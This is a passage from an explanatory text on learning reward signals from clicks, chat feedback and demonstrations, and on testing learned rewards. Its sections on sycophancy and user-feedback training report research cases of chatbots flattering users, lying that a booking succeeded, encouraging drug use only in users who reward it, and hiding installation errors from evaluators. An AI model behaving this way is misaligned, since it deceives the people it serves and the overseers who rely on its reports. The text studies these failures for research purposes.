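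Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as rational, beyond a preference for simplicity. A learner could use the same assumptions, but its designer would have to supply them.

Another reply is that biases are sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time, which would make the planner predictable from the time and effort that thinking takes. Armstrong and Mindermann object that working this out in practice seems extremely hard. They also argue that this approach would require human goals to match those of evolution, and the two differ.

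More modest approaches assume a particular kind of error. Evans and colleagues inferred preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and giving in to immediate temptation. This can separate the smoker's goal from the habit, but only if the true bias is among those considered. Armstrong and Mindermann call another method, then under review, promising. It starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the person. They note that it relies either on the person being close to noisily rational or on examples from which to learn the planner directly.

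Joshi and colleagues guarantee only that the learner matches the demonstrator, so they need no model of the planner. That may be enough when the demonstrator is a skilled surgeon, but not when it is someone who wants to stop smoking. In that case, the designer needs evidence about the person's errors from outside the demonstrations. One source is tasks with known rewards, such as games for money, in which the designer can measure how often and in what direction people go wrong. These measurements also give an estimate of the temperature, and so of the reward's scale. This approach assumes that people make the same errors in the game as in the task that matters, which the designer can check only by asking some of them what they were trying to do.

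## Reading reward from clicks and conversation

People often say what they were trying to do without being asked. Someone who tells a chatbot "No, I meant the other one" has rejected an answer and hinted at a better one. A language model can detect the rejection without data on this person's earlier reactions, so the designer doesn't have to learn the reward decoder $\psi$ from scratch.

In the guessing game, the learner needed an independence assumption to separate the person's judgement from everything else in the recording, and a baseline policy to tell approval from disapproval. When feedback is in ordinary words, a language model has already learned much of this in training. It can recognise "great" as praise and can usually distinguish a complaint about an answer from the answer's subject. It can therefore use the context, the action and the feedback together, a case in which no IGL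 method works in general.

Part of the assumption remains, because people must still use words in roughly the usual way and their approval must track the value of what they got. More data won't fix an error in the model's prior knowledge. If the model takes a sarcastic "great" for praise, training on more conversations will only repeat the mistake.

### A model that rereads its own games

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with a method called RESPECT. A person and a model looked at the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. The person knew which three to five were targets and described them in writing, and the model selected or deselected shapes. They won if the model selected exactly the targets within 20 turns. One shape could look like a bat or a lowercase "w", so people often had to correct the model.

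The model was IDEFICS2-8B, which handles both images and text. The researchers first trained it on 25 games between pairs of people, then repeated three steps:

1. The model played about 330 games with paid online workers.
2. The original version of IDEFICS2 reread each move and labelled the person's next message as positive or negative feedback. The prompt gave hints, such as that "undo" is usually negative and moving on to the next target is positive.
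3. The researchers retrained the player on all the moves labelled positive so far.

The share of games won rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds, and the average game shortened from 8.9 turns to 6.7. People getting better at describing shapes can explain little of the gain, since the first model won only 33% of its games when the researchers brought it back during the last round. Pairs of people won every game. The whole study, including five other versions of the method, took four weeks and 7,230 games and cost $11,180.

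The decoder received only text, so it couldn't check a move against the pictures, but it didn't need to because "not that one" means the same thing whatever the shape. More than 90% of the moves it marked as positive had drawn either approval or a neutral reply. It missed many other good moves, but this did little harm because losing a training example matters less than training on a mistake. Versions that also trained on negative labels did worse. Chen and colleagues explain that knowing one selection was wrong gives little information about which of the many others was right.

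The game suited the method because the workers had a single goal and a reason to cooperate, and most of their messages commented on the last move.

### Complaints in real chat logs

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for the same kind of signal in two collections of real conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. Most LMSYS users were testing and comparing chatbots, while those in WildChat used a free chatbot for everyday tasks and agreed to share their logs.

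The researchers labelled just over 100 conversations by hand. By the paper's counts, about 83% of the messages after the first contained feedback. Nearly all of it was negative, with users rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake or asking for something missing. The language model GPT-4o-mini caught only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. If both sets of figures are right, flagging every follow-up message would have been more accurate.

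Praise had a different problem, which was that the requests leading to it were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many of them were jailbreaks, and users were congratulating the chatbot for complying. Even a decoder that detected these users' approval perfectly would reward the compliance that the developer wants to prevent.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to questions whose original answers had drawn complaints. In one version they gave it only the question, and in another they also gave it the old answer and the complaint. For comparison, they had it answer randomly chosen questions too. They also tried KTO, a method that trains a model directly on the original answers, treating praised ones as good and criticised ones as bad. The table shows the results with WildChat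 data. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised answers (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random questions | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
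| New answers to criticised questions | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

New answers that used the complaint gave the best results on the short questions but the worst of the three kinds on the long ones, where Vicuna ended up below its starting point. With LMSYS data, the complaints helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again hurt both models on WildBench. Much of the improvement came from copying a stronger model, since new answers to random questions led to a large gain without any feedback.

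Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which helps with vague questions but hurts when the instructions are already clear. If a user asks for a plot and then complains that the y-axis has no label, the training example pairs the corrected answer with the first request and leaves out the complaint, so the model learns to add things that nobody asked for. Another possible cause is that the detector sometimes mistakes ordinary follow-up questions for complaints.

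### What a missing click means

Most users write nothing about an answer. They copy it, share it or leave. *ImplicitRM*, the method in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treats a copy as the product of two hidden variables:

$$y = r\,t.$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the user likes the answer, and $t$ is 1 if the user would, on this occasion, copy an answer they liked. The four combinations of $r$ and $t$ are the latent groups. The user copies the answer only when both are 1, so a missing copy could come from any of the other three groups.

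ImplicitRM trains one network to estimate the probability $p$ that the user likes the answer and another to estimate the probability $q$ that $t = 1$. For an answer that the user didn't copy, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(r = 1 \mid y = 0) = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{1 - pq}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 60% for two answers, one to a factual question and one in an open conversation. Users copy 90% of the factual answers they like but only 5% of the conversational ones.

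| Group, given no copy | Factual question | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Likes it, wouldn't copy | 13% | 59% |
| Dislikes it, would have copied a good one | 78% | 2% |
| Dislikes it, wouldn't copy anyway | 9% | 39% |

The missing copy is strong evidence against the factual answer but almost no evidence against the conversational one. ImplicitRM counts the factual answer as 13% of a positive example and 87% of a negative one, and the conversational answer as 59% of a positive example and 41% of a negative one. It then updates both networks, recalculates the groups and repeats. Each update raises an evidence lower bound on the likelihood of the observed copies.

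The paper proves that this training loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct. This is a strong assumption because the data determine only the product $pq$, as in the earlier example of a 10% copying rate, and the likelihood stays the same if the two networks swap roles. The guarantee therefore assumes the separation that the method is supposed to achieve. A designer could make the separation more credible by changing something that affects copying but not satisfaction, for example by showing a copy button to a random half of users.

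The experiments simulated copies from data sets with known ratings. The table shows how much of the variation in the true ratings each method explained, where 1 is perfect.

| Data set | Missing copies treated as dislikes | Best of the other methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Treating silence as dislike was clearly a mistake, but ImplicitRM only modestly outperformed the other corrections. A chatbot trained on the reward ImplicitRM learned from PKU-SafeRLHF scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a safety test, compared with 0.91 for the best other correction and 0.84 for the uncorrected reward.

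The simulated users were also simpler than real ones. The paper describes their chance of copying an answer as depending on the true rating. If nothing else affected that chance, the simulation left out the difference between factual and conversational answers that motivated the method. The method also assumes that every copy signals approval, so it would count someone who copies a wrong answer to paste into a complaint as satisfied.

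### Feedback that contains more than a score

A written reaction can contain more than approval. "The third step is wrong" identifies where the error is, and a decoder that turns the sentence into a 0 loses that location. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, prove how much work the extra detail can save. In their example, the learner has to find a sequence of $L$ correct reasoning steps, with $S$ candidates for each. The last column gives the rough size of the problem for four steps with ten candidates each.

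| Feedback | Difficulty grows as | Four steps, ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is right | $S^L$ | 10,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | $S L$ | 40 |
| How to correct the first mistake | $L$ | 4 |
| The full solution | Constant | 1 |

Xu and colleagues' learner never observes the reward. It starts with a set of *hypotheses*, each a text description of the task that would determine the reward of every action. Instead of conditional independence, they assume a *verifier*, which scores how badly a hypothesis conflicts with a piece of feedback. Suppose the hypotheses are that a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner guesses heads, and the feedback is "match". The verifier rules out the first hypothesis but does not determine which of the other two is true.

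They also assume that the feedback is *unbiased*, meaning that on average it conflicts with the true hypothesis no more than with any other. A user who praises bad work out of politeness breaks this assumption, because the praise conflicts less with a hypothesis under which the work is good than with the true one.

Their algorithm, HELiX, discards hypotheses that conflict too much with the feedback. If one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, it takes that action. Otherwise it chooses the action with the highest reward under any of them, which either yields a high reward or produces feedback that helps rule out more hypotheses. Its regret grows at most as $T^{3/4}$, or as $\sqrt{T}$ if the verifier's score is a squared error.

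Xu and colleagues tested HELiX on Battleship and Minesweeper with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model wrote several hypotheses, proposed the best action for each and scored every action under every hypothesis. This earned more reward than asking the model to reason once and act. The guarantee doesn't fully carry over because the same model supplies the hypotheses, the verifier and the reward scores, and any of them can be wrong. Xu and colleagues say it is still uncertain how well current models propose hypotheses that fit the history.

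*Feedback-conditional policies* use no numerical reward. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to produce an answer $a$ given the question $x$ and the feedback $y$ that the answer received. After training, favourable feedback, such as "correct and clear", is placed before a new question, and the model writes the kind of answer that tends to receive such feedback.

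This is inverse kinematics again, but the learner uses the predicted action as its policy instead of using it to decode a reward. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the model that wrote the training answers, the ideal result is

$$\pi(a \mid x, y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, a).$$

In the earlier example with five stories, one pleases the reader 90% of the time and each of the others 10%. A policy conditioned on good feedback would show the best story 69% of the time. If the learner collects new reactions under this policy and trains again, that share rises to 95%. Luo and colleagues also repeat the training in this way, and most of their improvement came from the repetition. Average accuracy on five sets of maths problems rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and to 38.7% after the repeated training. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, reached 38.4% using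 numerical scores from the same source.

GPT-5-nano wrote all the feedback, in the style of a professional reviewer. When it imitated casual users instead, accuracy in a comparable test fell from 35.3% to 32.8%. The procedure also partly relied on scores. The researchers chose one correct and one incorrect answer per question for the first stage, and used numerical scores to decide which feedback counted as favourable.

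Asking for praise can also make training unstable. When the requested feedback mentioned conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, received praise for being concise and then wrote even shorter ones. Luo and colleagues fixed this by removing feedback about length. Although their method uses no scores, it still trains the model to win approval. They prove that the ideal policy maximises the log-probability of receiving the requested feedback, with a penalty for straying from the original model.

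### Learning to win approval

Meta tested this kind of training on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which chatbot answers would receive a heart emoji, then trained the chatbot partly on those predictions. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. The researchers labelled all the others as negative, which is the shortcut ImplicitRM was designed to avoid.

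Still, across ten versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users left hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% when the predictor had a small weight in training and by 28% when it had a larger one. But scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and strong optimisation made the chatbot end messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

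Han and colleagues had noticed that people often use a heart to close a conversation warmly. In ImplicitRM's terms, a loving goodbye can make a satisfied user more likely to react without making anyone more satisfied. The 28% increase shows that the chatbot got better at attracting hearts, but not how much better it became for its users. Hearts were correlated with new users still being active in their second week, but that correlation comes from data collected before the chatbot was trained to attract them.

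OpenAI had a more public failure in 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that the ratings probably amplified the change in behaviour.

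This account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI calls its assessment early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback in general.

The account is clearer about why testing missed the problem. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests didn't include one for sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. That trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal used in training. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on such a test whether or not it has become more useful. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns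 about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Targeting the users who can be won over

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced more extreme behaviour in simulations. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to give it.

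The researchers then changed the second task so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This follows from the objective, since a policy that can distinguish users can give each group whatever earns its approval. The change would hardly show in average ratings, because winning over 2% of users can raise the overall approval rate by at most two percentage points.

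When a user rewards harmful advice, their approval doesn't reflect the advice's value. A better decoder can't fix this, because it would correctly detect that the user was pleased.

Williams and colleagues tried mixing standard safety data into the training set. This did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when safety data made up three quarters of the set, but it did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. They also tried having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was worse at recognising.

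The researchers simulated the users and told the simulator how to respond, so the experiments don't show how common such users are. In the 2% experiment, the descriptions portrayed the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although the researchers report that the result didn't rely on this wording. They found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

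### Keeping approval in a supporting role

One remedy is to reward a verified outcome and use people's reactions only to work out which steps helped. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this for customer service systems that talk to users and operate software. At the end of a conversation, a program checks whether the database is in the right state. The check gives one result for the whole conversation, so a useful question and a mistake the system later fixed receive the same credit.

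Their method, FACA, also scores each stretch of work by the user's next message. The score $f$ is 1 if the user confirms something, supplies requested information or closes the conversation, −1 if the user objects, asks for clarification or changes the goal, and 0 if the message is vague. The system attempts each task several times. For attempt $k$ and stretch $j$, the training signal is

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{outcome}}_k + \lambda\,\frac{f_{k,j} - \text{mean}_j}{\text{spread}_j},$$

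where the mean and spread cover all the attempts at the same point in the conversation. $A^{\text{outcome}}$ compares the final results in the same way. If three of four attempts get a positive reaction and one gets an objection, the second term is about $+0.3$ for each of the three and $-0.9$ for the fourth, with $\lambda = 0.5$. This helps most when all the attempts succeed or all fail, because comparing their outcomes then provides no signal. That happened in 39% of the groups for the smaller model and 31% for the larger one.

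Zhao and colleagues compared FACA with training on outcomes alone, using three runs of each. The table separates the two test areas that involve telephone support from the other seven.

| Model | Tasks | Outcome only | With reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Telephone support | 30.3% | 47.4% |
| | Seven other areas | 35.9% | 38.6% |
| 14 billion parameters | Telephone support | 38.5% | 83.2% |
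| | Seven other areas | 43.7% | 44.0% |

Nearly all of the larger model's gain came from telephone support. Users there carry out steps on their own phones, so they often report in their next message whether the last instruction worked. An airline customer usually can't see whether the system changed the right record, so their reaction is weaker evidence of the result.

In a single run with the smaller model, moving each reaction to a neighbouring stretch or randomising its sign removed the benefit, so both the content and the timing of the reactions mattered. The researchers limited $\lambda$ to 0.5 to keep the verified outcome dominant. The experiments used a simulated user that secretly labelled its own messages as confirmations, objections and so on. Real users don't label their messages, so a deployed version would need a decoder to infer the labels, and the decoder would make errors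 like those Liu and colleagues found in chat logs.

Checking the outcome would also have exposed the false claims in the booking experiment, because the booking system's records would have shown that no ticket existed. A conversation about whether to start drinking again leaves no such record, so the developer has to look for evidence beyond the user's immediate reaction, such as how the same person judges the advice months later.

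## Testing a recovered reward before optimising it

A developer can learn the true reward of a particular case from a booking record or a person's later judgement. A few hundred such cases are usually too few to train a large model, but they are enough to test a reward recovered by other means. The tests below are ordered from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most.

| Test | What a bad result means |
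|---|---|
| Check the sign on cases of known value | If the decoder is nearly always wrong, it is reversed and needs flipping. If it is right about half the time, it hasn't found the reward. |
| Look for anything besides the reward that predicts the feedback | The method's independence assumption is false. The developer needs a looser assumption or a cleaner signal. |
| Refit with new seeds and data, then compare the rewards | The data don't determine the reward, so the policy will depend partly on luck. |
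| Optimise a little and label what the new policy does | The policy is exploiting errors. The developer should stop, add the new labels and refit. |

Twenty cases, ten good and ten bad, are usually enough to check whether a decoder has the sign of the reward right. A decoder that reads each kind correctly 80% of the time will get more than half of the twenty right in 99.7% of tests. The even split matters because if 18 of the cases were bad, a decoder that calls everything bad would score 18 out of 20.

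Each sign that can flip separately needs its own twenty labelled cases, so AI-IGL needs sixty in the three-digit game. The operators of a news feed can't collect twenty for every reader, so they should collect labels from the readers most likely to violate the baseline assumption, such as those who seem to enjoy nearly everything.

### Labels from people who see only part of the result

These tests are no more reliable than the labels they use. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who judge a system's work from an incomplete record. In its main example, an assistant installs drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package, and the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. The evaluator sees only a log, and the assistant can either run the installation normally or suppress its error messages. If the log shows nothing about CUDA, the evaluator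 thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it.

| What happens after the drivers are installed | True value | What the log shows | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | Success | 11 |
| CUDA fails visibly | −4 | An error | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the assistant hides it | −5 | Nothing | −2 |
| The assistant doesn't try | 1 | Nothing | −2 |

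The honest policy is worth $(11-4)/2 = 3.5$, and the evaluator values it correctly. The concealing policy is worth $(11-5)/2 = 3.0$, but the evaluator values it at $(11-2)/2 = 4.5$, so a reward fitted to this evaluator's comparisons favours concealment no matter how many comparisons are used. The evaluator's preference reverses only if they believe a silent log hides a failure more than five times out of six.

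Lang and colleagues prove that when such training selects a policy that isn't the best, and the best policy doesn't look best to the evaluator, the selected policy has at least one of two faults. It makes evaluators overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best policy, or it gives up real value to stop them underestimating it. For example, an assistant with the second fault might prove that it did the work by printing a long log nobody wants. The proof assumes that what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees.

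Modelling the evaluator's beliefs can help. In four simulated cases, ordinary training produced a suboptimal policy every time, while a version given the evaluator's exact beliefs produced the best policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of those results to luck. That version failed on the CUDA case above. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the comparisons can't show how much the evaluator values each kind of success separately.

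A reward learned from this evaluator would pass every test that used the same evaluator's labels, so at least some of the known cases have to come from someone who checks the machine itself.

### Testing the assumed independence

Suppose that, in the version of the guessing game where the person hums or clicks their tongue, the developer asked after each of 300 rounds whether the guess was right. These counts are invented for illustration.

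| | Machine showed a 7 | Machine showed a 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 45 hums, 5 clicks | 30 hums, 20 clicks |
| Wrong guess | 10 hums, 90 clicks | 11 hums, 89 clicks |

The comparison has to stay within a row, because a digit that is right more often should draw more hums. If the digit made no difference after a right guess, each cell in the first row would have about 37.5 hums and 12.5 clicks. The chi-squared statistic divides each squared gap between a count and its expected value by that expected value, and adds up the results:

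$$2 \times \frac{7.5^2}{37.5} + 2 \times \frac{7.5^2}{12.5} = 12.$$

Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 1,900 tests. The digit therefore affects how the person reacts to a right guess, and the reward-only assumption is false. The second row gives 0.05, which is no evidence of a difference.

The violation matters when the machine is unsure what the person is thinking. If the machine can tell exactly, the violation does no harm, because a right guess still gets far more hums than a wrong one. But suppose the person is thinking of a 9 with probability 55% and a 7 with probability 45%. Showing the 9 gets a hum with probability $0.55 \times 0.6 + 0.45 \times 0.11 = 0.38$, and showing the 7 gets one with probability $0.45 \times 0.9 + 0.55 \times 0.1 = 0.46$. A policy that maximises hums will show the 7, even though the 9 is more likely to be right.

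AI-IGL allows the digit on the screen to affect the feedback, so it may still be usable. To find out, the developer can compare the feedback on wrong guesses of 7 when the person was thinking of an 8 with the feedback when they were thinking of a 9. Correct guesses of 7 can't help, because the person was always thinking of a 7.

A test may find nothing because it has too little data. With a fifth of the data and the same proportions, the first row would give a statistic of 2.4, which chance exceeds 12% of the time. For brain signals or text, the classifier check described earlier can replace the table of counts. If satisfaction comes in degrees, sorting it into bands can cause false alarms, because one action may produce slightly better outcomes than another within the same band.

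### Comparing refitted rewards

Watching a trained policy is a poor way to judge the reward it was trained on. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C. A system trained on a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B will still go to A. The mistake shows only when A becomes unreachable and the system goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

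The developer can instead fit the reward several times, with different random seeds and different samples of data, and compare the resulting functions directly. Subtracting one function from another doesn't show whether they lead to the same behaviour. Doubling a reward changes its values but not the best decisions, and a tiny reward is numerically close to its negative even though optimising them leads to opposite behaviour.

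Gleave and colleagues' distance, *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes potential shaping, constants and scale. It first replaces each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are independent random states and actions. The cat that moves between a kitchen and a garden shows the effect. Its original and shaped rewards look quite different, but with uniform sampling they have the same EPIC form.

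| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | EPIC form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to kitchen | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Kitchen to garden | 0 | 9 | 0.45 |
| Garden to garden | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Garden to kitchen | 1 | −9 | −0.45 |

EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of steps. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 here.

The distance depends on which steps are compared. Suppose the learner has stored the 9 as a reward for *trying* to go out, the error that made the cat push at a locked door. The distance is still 0 over the four steps that are possible with the door open, but it is 0.91 over all eight combinations of start, action and end, which include failed attempts. EPIC can therefore expose an error that would appear only in a different environment, if the test includes steps from that environment. But EPIC also evaluates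 learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022).

A small EPIC distance limits regret. If $K$ measures how well the chosen steps cover what the two optimal policies do, the regret is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}.$$

This bound is loose. For the cat, with all eight combinations weighted equally, $K$ is 8 and the factor multiplying the distance is at least 900. The most reward the cat can collect is 10, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 1%.

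Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, introduce a family of distances with a stronger guarantee. A *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison) distance takes account of where actions actually lead, so it ignores rewards for impossible steps as well as shaping and scale. One version replaces the reward with

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[R(s,a,s') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\bigr],$$

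where $V^\pi$ is the value of each state under any fixed policy, such as acting at random. It then divides the result by its overall size and measures how far apart the two rewards are.

The STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. Otherwise, the worst-case regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two fixed multiples of the distance. EPIC has no lower limit, and its upper limit can exceed that whole gap. But STARC's guarantee covers only the environment used to calculate the distance. With the door open, the distance between the cat's two rewards is zero regardless of how the learner stored the 9, so the developer would have to recompute it with the door locked.

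Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. But distances estimated from samples can be far off. In a simulated reaching task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of 0, while the estimated distance to the exactly opposite reward was 1.71. A developer should therefore first measure the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it, and treat distances up to that size as noise.

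A simpler comparison is enough for one-step problems such as chatbot replies. Subtracting each prompt's average score removes the constants, and correlating the remaining scores removes the effect of scale. In tasks that can end early, a constant added to the reward matters, so the comparison should include the steps after the end, with their reward fixed at 0.

### When every refit makes the same mistake

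Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different techniques and trusting the largest group. Agreement between refits of a single method is weaker evidence, because the refits share that method's assumptions. For example, every refit could repeat the smart speaker's mistake of treating loud music as the reward.

For demonstrations, the shared assumption is a model of how people act on their preferences. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors in this model are harmless, given unlimited data. A learner that assumes people always act optimally has no guarantee if they deviate at all. A learner that assumes *Boltzmann rationality*, where an action's probability rises exponentially with its value, still finds the right optimal policies as long as people take every action sometimes and the best action most often. This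 covers a commuter who makes mistakes at random, but not someone who wants to quit smoking and usually smokes. Recovering the order of all policies, which matters if the best one becomes unavailable, requires the learner to be right about everything except the temperature, which sets how random people's choices are.

Errors about the discount factor are more serious. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that even an arbitrarily small error can put the learned reward at a STARC distance of about 0.5 from the true reward, where a distance of 1 means that the two rank policies in opposite order. The same is true of errors about where actions lead.

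For example, suppose the cat's discount factor is 0.89 and the observer assumes 0.90. Shaping with a factor of 0.90 doesn't change how well a reward fits, so the observer may recover a reward shaped by a potential of −1,000 for the garden. When someone plans with the true factor, the shaping no longer cancels and leaves $(0.90-0.89)\times(-1{,}000) = -10$ for every step that ends in the garden, which outweighs the 1 the cat gets for being there.

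This is a worst case, since few algorithms would choose such an extreme potential. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the allowed rewards might avoid the problem, provided the true reward is still among them. A practical check is to refit with several plausible discount factors and see whether the resulting policies change.

They also prove that no continuous model of behaviour guarantees a small error in the reward when the error in the observed behaviour is small. Two commuters with opposite but very weak preferences might take the coast road on 50.1% and 49.9% of mornings, so a slight error in the observed behaviour could make one look like the other. STARC ignores scale, so it counts this as the largest possible mistake, although it would matter little to either commuter.

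People who are still learning a task reveal even less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that if the observer knows only that the person's average regret eventually vanishes, the observer can learn only the preferred action in each state, not how the alternatives compare.

### Low error, high regret

A learned reward can be accurate on its test data and still produce a bad policy, because the policy changes which cases come up. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good and worth 1, and nearly all the rest are poor and worth 0. One answer in a thousand contains an invented citation and is also worth 0, but the learned reward gives it 2. Every other score is exact, so the average error is 0.002, and the learned reward gives the better answer the higher score in 99.8% of pairs where one answer is better.

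The developer then trains the chatbot to maximise the reward $r$, with the usual KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Good answers | Invented citations | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
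| 1 | 73% | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 77% | 23% | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 98% | 1.98 | 0.02 |

Lightly optimising the learned reward improves the answers, but optimising it heavily ruins them, even though the learned reward keeps rising throughout. A larger test set from the same source would barely change the measured accuracy, because invented citations would still appear in only one answer in a thousand.

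*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into true quality and a spurious feature that raters favoured. If the two are correlated in the training data but not in use, optimisation can favour outputs that have the feature without the quality. The paper constructs a case with two possible outputs in which training lowers the true acceptance rate, even though the reward seemed predictive beforehand.

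### What benchmark scores predict

Developers of language models often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model mostly has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They also used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model. Benchmark scores had a 0.87 correlation with the quality of the chosen answers.

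The score was much less useful for training. Malik and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. But reward models built from a different base model than the policy often failed to improve it, even when they scored near the top. They conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient, and advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

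The difference between the two uses fits the citation example, since choosing among 16 answers keeps a policy close to its usual behaviour, while training can move it far away.

*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The accuracy of the verdicts only weakly predicted how well the trained policies performed. A score that also checked the reasons predicted performance much better, with a correlation of 0.95 on the HelpSteer3 data. One possible explanation is that some verdicts are right for reasons that stop holding once the policy changes.

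*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which studies rewards tailored to individual users, compares three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the ranking of the policies that PPO trained on those models. The rank correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and, for the paper's own benchmark, 0.37. To two decimal places, all three are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the study ranked only six models. With so few models, even 0.37 could easily be chance. After using a benchmark to rule out bad reward models, one still needs short training runs to choose between the good ones.

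### Optimising gently and labelling again

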